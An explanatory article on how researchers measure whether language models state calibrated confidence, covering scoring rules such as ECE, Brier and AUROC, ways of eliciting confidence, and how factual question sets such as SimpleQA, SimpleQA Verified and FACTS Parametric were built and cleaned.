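# Factual and adversarial question sets for testing whether language models express calibrated confidence

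## What does calibrated confidence mean, and how is it measured?

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so someone who cannot check an answer needs another sign of whether to trust it. One possible sign is a confidence stated with the answer, either as a number such as 80% or a phrase such as "almost certain". A model's confidence is calibrated if, at each level, it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right.

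To measure calibration, researchers ask the model a set of questions, record its answer and confidence for each one, and mark the answers against a list of reference answers. They then compare the confidences with the marks, which are one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, describe a model that had to name the year in which the painter Jasper Johns commissioned the sculptor Richard Serra to make a splash piece. The model answered 1961 and put its confidence at 75%. The right year is 1969. It is tempting to call this overconfidence, but a single answer can't show that. A calibrated model gets a quarter of its 75% answers wrong, and this could be one of them. It takes a pile of answers at or near 75% to tell, and if only 40% of the pile is right, the model is overconfident at that level. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022),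 in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use the standard condition for perfect calibration, which in plain notation is

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A model can be well calibrated without being right often. If it answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and attaches 30% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated. But it is not much use, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 right answers from the rest. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model can have almost any combination of high or low accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so researchers need more than one score.

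### Scoring twenty answers

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 50% confidence. Six of the first ten answers are right, and five of the second ten are right. In the formulas, $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $n$ is the number of answers.

The simplest score is the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy:

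$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

Here average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.55, so the gap is +0.15. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Errors can cancel, so a model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half has a gap of zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. It sorts the answers into $B$ groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the size of the gap in each bin regardless of sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

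$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For the twenty answers, this gives ½ × |0.60 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.15. A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, with each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. This model has one point on the diagonal, at (0.5, 0.5), and one far below it, at (0.9, 0.6).

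Errors can still cancel out within a bin, and researchers must choose how to define the bins. Some make them equally wide, while others put the same number of answers in each. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width in *ConfidenceBench* and note that the result is sensitive to this choice. Published ECE figures therefore don't always measure the same quantity.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

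$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. Each answer at 50% adds 0.25, whether it is right or wrong. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25 = 5.8, and dividing by the twenty answers gives an average of 0.29.

A second model that gives the same answers but attaches 55% confidence to all of them has an ECE of zero, because its accuracy is 55%. Its Brier score, 0.2475, is also better than the first model's. But its confidence is useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe more generally, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE and no discrimination.

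The usual score for discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which has a friendlier definition than its name suggests. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

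An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The first model has eleven right answers and nine wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs. In 30 of them the right answer has the higher confidence, and in 49 the two tie, so AUROC is 54.5/99, or 0.55. The second model ties on every pair and gets 0.5. A third model gives the same answers but attaches 60% confidence to the first ten and 50% to the rest.

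| Confidence on the two groups of ten | Signed gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 55% and 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |

The last two rows have the same ECE and only slightly different Brier scores. The first model's Brier score of 0.29 is 0.2475 + 0.045 − 0.0025. The first term depends only on accuracy (0.55 × 0.45). The second is the penalty for miscalibration, half the answers times the square of a 30-point gap. The third is the credit for discrimination, which is tiny because the accuracies of the two confidence groups, 60% and 50%, are so close. The Brier score therefore combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination, and it can fall just because a model gets more questions right. When a paper reports a lower Brier score as "better calibration", it is worth checking whether accuracy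 also changed.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability that they actually believe. The Brier score has this property, and the proof is short. Take a forecaster who believes that an answer has probability $q$ of being right and who reports $p$. With probability $q$ the penalty is $(1-p)^2$, and with probability $1-q$ it is $p^2$. The expected penalty is

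$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the reported probability. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so reporting a probability that is too high or too low worsens the score on average.

The Brier score squares the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an outcome is 70% likely. If the penalty were the unsquared difference, reporting 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% would have an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

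The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is the lowest expected score a forecaster can get, and they get it by reporting $q$. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this figure as a baseline, and five of the fifteen models they tested scored worse. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since a forecaster who reports their long-run accuracy on every question gets a perfect score.

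### A model that is badly calibrated but still informative

The model that always answers at 55% is calibrated but uninformative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability of success for each. These are forecasts about research mathematics rather than confidence in factual answers, but they are scored in the same way. The researchers removed 13 entries that were already solved or badly posed, and the model settled nine of the remaining 87.

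| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

This table is a reliability diagram in numbers. The model is overconfident by more than 40 points in every row, and its average confidence is 0.617 against a success rate of 0.103. ECE is 0.513, practically equal to the signed gap because the error has the same direction in every bin. The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score. But the share of problems solved rises from row to row until the last, which holds a single problem, and AUROC is 0.714. The 17 problems to which the model gave 75% or more contained four of the nine solutions. A mathematician choosing which problems to work on could use the model's ranking and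 ignore the percentages.

The 0.714 is rough because there were only nine successes, and some of them shared a proof strategy. The model was clearly overconfident, but it chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, so the experiment doesn't show how it would use probabilities below 50%.

### Ways of obtaining a confidence

The method used to obtain a model's confidences matters a good deal, because the same model can look well calibrated by one method and badly calibrated by another.

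A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On multiple-choice questions, these probabilities can serve directly as confidences. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models questions with lettered options. One example asks for the first president of the United States and lists George Washington as option (B), so the model's confidence in that answer is the probability it assigns to "(B)". The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was well calibrated on a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It also depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option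 with "none of the above", both calibration and accuracy dropped because the models were strongly biased against choosing it.

Without lettered options, the method can underestimate a model's confidence when an answer can be worded in several ways. A model might divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so that each string looks improbable even though together they hold nearly all the probability. Lin and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about how to express a claim from uncertainty about the claim itself.

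Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence by turning the model's own answer into a multiple-choice question. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence, which they call P(True). With no solved examples in the prompt, these values were poorly calibrated and sat close to 50%. Including twenty examples helped, as did showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This prediction was very well calibrated on held-out trivia questions of the kind used in training, but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of questions, usually because it was too low.

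In the same study, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked very poorly calibrated. Companies use RLHF to train chat models further on people's judgements of their answers, which pushes the token probabilities towards whichever answers earn the most reward. Raising the model's temperature to 2.5, which flattens all the probabilities by the same rule, largely corrected its calibration on three tasks. Outsiders often can't make this correction, because many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities.

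The alternative is to have the model write down its confidence, called stated confidence. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn to do this. They built a suite of 21 types of arithmetic question and measured how often GPT-3 got each sub-type right. They then trained it, using only addition and subtraction questions, to write that rate after its answers. On test questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime below 208", stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than token probabilities (0.374) or a constant guess (0.341). On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, which was no better than a constant guess and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

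In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, without training them to do so. They compared these percentages with agreement among repeated samples, a method that asks the model the same question several times and uses the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. (They describe this as estimating the model's conditional probability, but for the chat models in their main comparison they counted answers over ten samples.) On TriviaQA, a collection of questions by trivia enthusiasts, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 by agreement and 0.024 by stated percentage. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, both methods did badly, with ECEs of 0.445 and 0.350 respectively.

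Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most likely one lowered the TruthfulQA figure to 0.198. Tian and colleagues link this to findings in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The extra guesses mostly lowered GPT-4's stated confidence and did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which is higher when a model's mistakes are concentrated at low confidence, went from 0.622 to 0.619.

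The researchers also tested hedging words. The model chose a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted each phrase into a probability in two ways. One conversion used a survey of 123 people on what such phrases mean to them. The other used the model's accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.241 with the survey conversion and 0.082 with the accuracy conversion. The calibration score therefore depends partly on how the phrases are converted, and a model can use "likely" consistently and still mislead anyone who takes the word in its ordinary sense.

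The methods have changed little since, but prompts have grown more explicit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares methods including stated percentages, several guesses, agreement among samples and token probabilities. One prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and then defines 0, 70 and 100.

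### How stated confidence behaves now

Current models use very few of the numbers on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on exam questions, school mathematics and TruthfulQA, and found that each model's three most frequent numbers covered at least 78% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. The 21-point gap on those questions contributes about 0.14 (0.684 × 0.21) to Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE), which is nearly all of the total of 0.15.

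The clustering also makes ECE less reliable, because most bins are empty or nearly empty. Discrimination was still better than one might expect, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Dai and Wang got slightly more informative confidence from every model by asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead, which suggests that part of the problem is that models tend to give particular round numbers.

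Small models are worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also finds that the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. This is in slight tension with Tian and colleagues' result, but they studied larger models and mainly claimed better calibration, and a better-calibrated method can still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

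Wang and colleagues examined the effect of including the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, in the reward used to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. Before this training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses had a confidence below 50%, and such training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. The model mostly shifted among a few high confidence values until their average roughly matched its success rate. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Honest reports of confidence provably minimise the Brier score, but training is not guaranteed to produce them.

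### Reasoning models and longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested the calibration of four reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models dated from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking. Each was asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on five question sets. Even after this working, the models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated of the four.

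Measured calibration depended heavily on the questions. It appeared good on ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions), where every model got more than 90% right. It was much worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions where no model reached 40%. Across the five sets, expected calibration error (ECE) rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. A model that stated roughly 90% confidence on every question would produce the same pattern. Its ECE would be near zero on a set where it got 90% right and near 0.5 on one where it got 40% right, even though its confidence was the same on both. Good calibration on an easy set is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated in general.

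Mei and colleagues' headline finding is that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their detailed results are more mixed. They varied the amount of reasoning only for Claude and o3-mini. Averaged over all five sets, more reasoning raised accuracy and slightly improved calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, ECE rose and accuracy hardly changed, since reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

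They also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, and confidence in the wrong answers rose there too. This result is weaker than it sounds because accuracy on those questions is zero by construction. Even a calibrated model would look overconfident on them, and a model that rightly grows more confident overall could also become somewhat more confident on the questions it still misses.

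A second pass with a different instruction sometimes helped more. When Mei and colleagues had a fresh session look for flaws in the reasoning behind the Serra answer, 1961, confidence in that answer dropped from 75% to 20%. Across the harder question sets, this procedure improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened Claude's.

Results from newer models are somewhat more favorable to reasoning effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three effort settings on 200 multiple-choice questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but was no better at high effort (0.121). The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so this result is compatible with what Mei and colleagues found on GPQA. It leaves open whether more reasoning would help on questions where the model lacks the relevant fact.

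## How is a set of factual questions built so that confidence can be checked?

A calibration score compares a model's confidence in its answers with whether an answer key marks them correct. If the key is wrong or omits an acceptable answer, a model that is right and justifiably confident can look overconfident. People who build factual question sets therefore put much of their work into finding questions whose answers nobody can reasonably dispute.

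The usual reference point is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built, and Google researchers later published a fairly harsh account of its flaws.

### What makes a question gradable

A question should state the scope of its answer so that only one answer is correct. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" can be answered correctly with either "Chicago" or "the law firm Sidley & Austin". Wei and colleagues therefore required their writers to specify "which city" or "which company", and to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of just "when".

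The answer must also stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in a running television series can go out of date with the next season, so the writer has to name a season. Wei and colleagues didn't let writers add "as of 2023" because they thought it would make the questions contrived. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that all models with training data up to that date could be compared fairly.

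| Loose question | Problem | Tightened question |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? | A city and a law firm are both right | In which city did they meet? |
| When did Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" go gold? | A year and a full date both answer it | On what day, month and year did it go gold? |
| Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | The answer can change with a new season | Who is her partner in Season 13? |
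| How far apart are these two cities? | Driving and flying distances differ | What is the driving distance between them? |

The last row illustrates a fault that Wei and colleagues found in their finished set, so clear rules don't catch everything.

A usable question also needs evidence for its answer, normally a web page. Other people can then check the answer key, and the builders can recheck the evidence when a model's answer differs from the key.

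The set needs questions of varying difficulty because calibration has to be tested at every level of confidence. It should include questions the model reliably answers correctly, some it answers correctly only part of the time and some it almost always gets wrong. If the model answers nearly every question correctly, there are too few uncertain answers to test whether those given with 40% confidence are correct about 40% of the time. SimpleQA's rules address only one end of this range, since they were designed to exclude easy questions.

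### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions with answers. For each question, the writer linked to a supporting page and then marked four answers from OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none of the four was incorrect, the writer had to drop the question and start another.

For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one of these with the weaker GPT-3.5, to make the questions slightly easier and get some signal from small models. (The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), gives a looser version of the rule, in which "most questions" had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.)

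The one-in-four rule can admit a fair number of easy questions. If each of the four answers to a question has an independent 90% chance of being right, at least one will be wrong about 34% of the time, and the question will be kept. But the rule selects questions partly because models failed on them, and this selection alone can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

ChatGPT then screened the questions for violations of the other criteria, such as missing units or several possible answers, and the team sent any that failed back to their writers. ChatGPT also corrected grammar and punctuation.

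A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer that would stay the same over time. The team dropped the question if it failed either test or if the two trainers' answers disagreed. Together, the trainers supplied two to four sources per question, which had to come from at least two websites. Wikipedia was by far the most common source, cited for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

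To estimate how many faulty questions remained, the team gave a random sample of 1,000 to a third trainer. The automatic grader marked 56 of the third trainer's answers, or 5.6%, as wrong, and Wei and colleagues went through them by hand:

| Reason for the disagreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader marked a right answer as wrong | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
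| The question or its reference answer had a real fault | 28 |

The published error estimate of about 3% comes from the 28 questions with real faults. Some were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on others, such as the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Still others had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

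Allowing only for sampling error, 28 faults in 1,000 questions imply a true rate of roughly 2% to 4%. The estimate also assumes that the grader never passed a wrong answer from the third trainer. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken claim, perhaps because one website had copied it from another, their answers would agree and the check would miss the error.

### How the answers are graded

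Wei and colleagues have ChatGPT compare each answer with the reference answer and give it one of three labels. In one of their examples, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

An answer is *correct* if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. If the reference answer is Weghorst, then "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk might have scored too. An answer is *not attempted* if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, as when a model replies that it doesn't know. The researchers read 300 graded answers, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader on only two.

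The grader ignores hedges, so a right name counts as correct and a wrong one as incorrect even if the model adds that it isn't sure. This suits calibration because giving partial credit for sounding unsure would mix the model's confidence into the outcome that the confidence is supposed to predict.

The original instructions require a numerical answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 120k, then 124k and 115k both pass because they round to 120k, while 113k fails. But if the reference answer is 8,282, only 8,282 passes.

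### SimpleQA's two calibration tests

In one of the paper's two calibration tests, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Asking for a guess discourages the model from skipping the questions it finds hardest. The researchers sorted the answers into 15 equal-width confidence bins and plotted accuracy against stated confidence.

Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but for all the models it was well below the confidence they stated. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini.

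The other test measured confidence by agreement among repeated samples, as Tian and colleagues had done with ten samples per question. Wei and colleagues took 100 samples per question at temperature 1, which leaves a model's token probabilities unchanged. With 100 samples, confidence could vary in steps of one percentage point instead of ten.

Accuracy again rose with confidence for every model. The accuracy of o1-preview roughly matched its confidence, so it looked well calibrated by this measure even though its stated percentages were too high.

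The match is harder to interpret because the researchers counted how often an answer occurred by comparing text, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers. Splitting one answer into several lowers its apparent frequency, which can make an overconfident model look calibrated. The prompt put the answer in its own field, which probably kept the wording fairly uniform, but it is unclear how much splitting remained.

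These results describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. But other researchers still use the question set with their own confidence prompts, as Mei and colleagues did when they tested reasoning models.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether their set was hard only for OpenAI's models. They pointed to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o got about 38.6%. Claude may have skipped questions it would have missed, or the way the questions were selected may have made the set harder for GPT-4o, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

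### What Google found wrong with SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They criticized the original set for wrong reference answers, a narrow range of sources, too many questions of certain kinds and a lot of repetition, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

They suspect that the writers' incentives were to blame. Writers needed a model to fail on each question, so one who noticed that GPT-4 was bad at the founding dates of Colombian municipalities could keep writing questions about them.

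Repetition matters for calibration because the answers all depend on much the same knowledge. The 119 questions make up 2.7% of the set. If a model stated 80% confidence on all of them and got 10% right, this one gap in its knowledge would add about two percentage points to its average overconfidence.

Haas and colleagues filtered the questions in stages and tracked the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The F-score combines accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions into a single number.

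| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow no shared source pages | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicts over non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
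| Resolve conflicts over numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that three models all solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The researchers used embeddings to find questions with similar meanings. An embedding represents a question as a list of numbers, so a program can measure how close two questions are. To find similar wording, the researchers compared the questions' words, giving more weight to unusual ones, and then reviewed the close matches by hand.

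The publisher stage removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because their source pages belonged to websites that restrict how AI companies use their content. SimpleQA covers obscure facts that may appear on only a few sites, so if a developer respected those restrictions, its model's training data might not include those facts.

Balancing mainly reduced the share of questions with dates as answers. These made up 32.8% of the original set, so a model that was especially weak on dates would have scored lower. They make up 22% of the new set, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently. The share of questions about places rose from 9.9% to 15%.

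The researchers then looked for disagreements among the original sources and several models with web search. They removed 101 questions with non-numeric answers because the questions were ambiguous or the sources supported different answers. They removed another 44 because the numbers they found differed from SimpleQA's answer by more than 5%. The removed questions were 12% of the 1,218 that reached this stage, four times OpenAI's estimated error rate.

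The two figures aren't directly comparable. Haas and colleagues removed questions when sources conflicted, even if SimpleQA's answer was right. In earlier stages they had also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, which are probably faulty more often than the rest. Even so, the 12% figure suggests that the harder part of SimpleQA has a higher share of bad questions than the 3% average.

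### Ranges for numbers and clearer rules for hedges

Haas and colleagues also replaced the significant-figure rule with an acceptable range for each number. Under the old rule, a model that answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578, a difference of 46. If the model had stated 95% confidence, the answer would have counted as serious overconfidence.

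The width of the range depends on the question. Small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, still require an exact match. Medium-sized quantities generally get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. The range for the castle runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Of the numeric answers the researchers sorted this way, 44% required an exact match and 42% got the 1% margin. This change alone raised the F-score of the same Gemini model from 56.5 to 58.4.

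To find other weaknesses in the grading, they had the grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature and then read the answers whose marks varied most. Some of these answers added correct but unnecessary details, and others listed several candidates without choosing one. They revised the instructions so that the grader ignores extra information and judges a hedged answer by its final choice. An answer with no final choice counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing every plausible name.

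Cleaning made the set easier, so the researchers compensated by dropping 73 questions that all three of their filtering models had answered correctly. Average scores ended up almost the same as on the original SimpleQA, partly by design, because the cleaning raised scores and the final filter lowered them.

### The latest scores, and why search must be off

In results Haas and colleagues published in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy without tools, at 55.3%, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 51.6% and GPT-5 at 50.9%. With tools, performance was nearly perfect, because dates and names are easy to look up. A calibration test with search on would mostly measure a model's confidence in its search results, so search has to be off to test confidence in the model's own knowledge.

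Scores have risen quickly since then. Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, reports 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 74% for that model, released in February 2026, and 47% for an Anthropic model released the same month. Its highest listed score for any model is 94%. Epoch AI generally aims to follow Google's method, which excludes search, but doesn't explicitly say that search is off in its own runs.

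Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, and since August 2026 it has told models to guess. Its prompt includes the instruction that there is no penalty for being wrong and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". Before this change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so their scores reflected their tendency to decline as well as their knowledge. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and it withdrew the older scores.

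The same change would help a calibration test, because a prompt that gets nearly every model to answer nearly every question largely removes differences in which questions they answer. If one model answers every question and another answers only the 20% that are easiest for it, their confidences come from different sets of questions, and comparing their ECE would be close to meaningless.

The strongest model answers 94% of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, so the set is no longer much of a test of that model's calibration, and harder questions are needed. The model could reach an ECE of 0.01 on the current set just by stating 95% confidence on every question.

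### Older question sets and the use of rare facts

SimpleQA exists because Wei and colleagues judged that its predecessors, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had become too easy for the models of 2024. TriviaQA, the trivia collection that Tian and colleagues used, dates from 2017. Natural Questions, from 2019, uses queries that people typed into Google and takes the answers from Wikipedia. Both contain many questions about well-known subjects.

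Asking about more obscure facts makes a question harder, because a model has fewer chances to learn a fact that appears on two web pages than one that appears on thousands. SimpleQA therefore includes questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, or whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database. It measures the popularity of each question's subject by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. A researcher can sort the questions from popular to obscure and check whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If accuracy drops from 90% to 20% while confidence stays near 90%, the model is overconfident on questions about obscure subjects.

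An important advantage of selecting questions by rarity rather than by model failure is that the researcher can set the difficulty without looking at any model's answers. But page views are a rough guide to rarity, because they measure interest in the subject, and the question may concern a minor detail about it. For example, the date "Cry Pretty" went gold is obscure even though its singer, Carrie Underwood, is famous.

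### How Google built FACTS Parametric

Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, selects questions using both rarity and model failure. Its Parametric part tests how well models answer without search, using only what training stored in their parameters. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,104 questions, half public and half private.

They began with questions that reflected the interests of many users, instead of asking writers to invent some. They chose the least frequent qualifying topics because popular questions tend to be easy. They then used automatic filters to find questions about a single, stable fact with a short, unambiguous answer.

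The filters also excluded yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the answer. These questions can still test calibration, since a model that is guessing can correctly state 50% confidence. But a model that assigns "yes" a 20% probability should answer "no" with 80% confidence, so there is no reason for its confidence in its chosen answer to fall below 50%. Open-ended questions can test the full range of confidence.

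Gemini 2.5 Pro then used search to produce a provisional answer to each question. The researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. They chose Wikipedia because developers widely use it as training data, so a model that gets the question wrong has probably encountered the fact but failed to learn or recall it.

Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then tried to answer the questions without search. The researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong. They used open-weight models so that they would not be choosing questions specifically because the commercial models they planned to evaluate got them wrong.

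This is much stricter than SimpleQA's rule. If each model had an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would have a 94% chance of passing SimpleQA's filter and a 3% chance of passing this one. The filter was also especially likely to keep questions for which Gemini's provisional answer was mistaken, because at this stage a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from Gemini's, even if it was true.

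Three human annotators therefore checked each remaining question and its answer, using the wider web as well as the page that Gemini had found. They had to reject an answer if reliable sources contradicted it, if they could find no support for it, or if the matter was in dispute. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. When an annotator proposed a correction, another annotator reviewed it and could discard the question.

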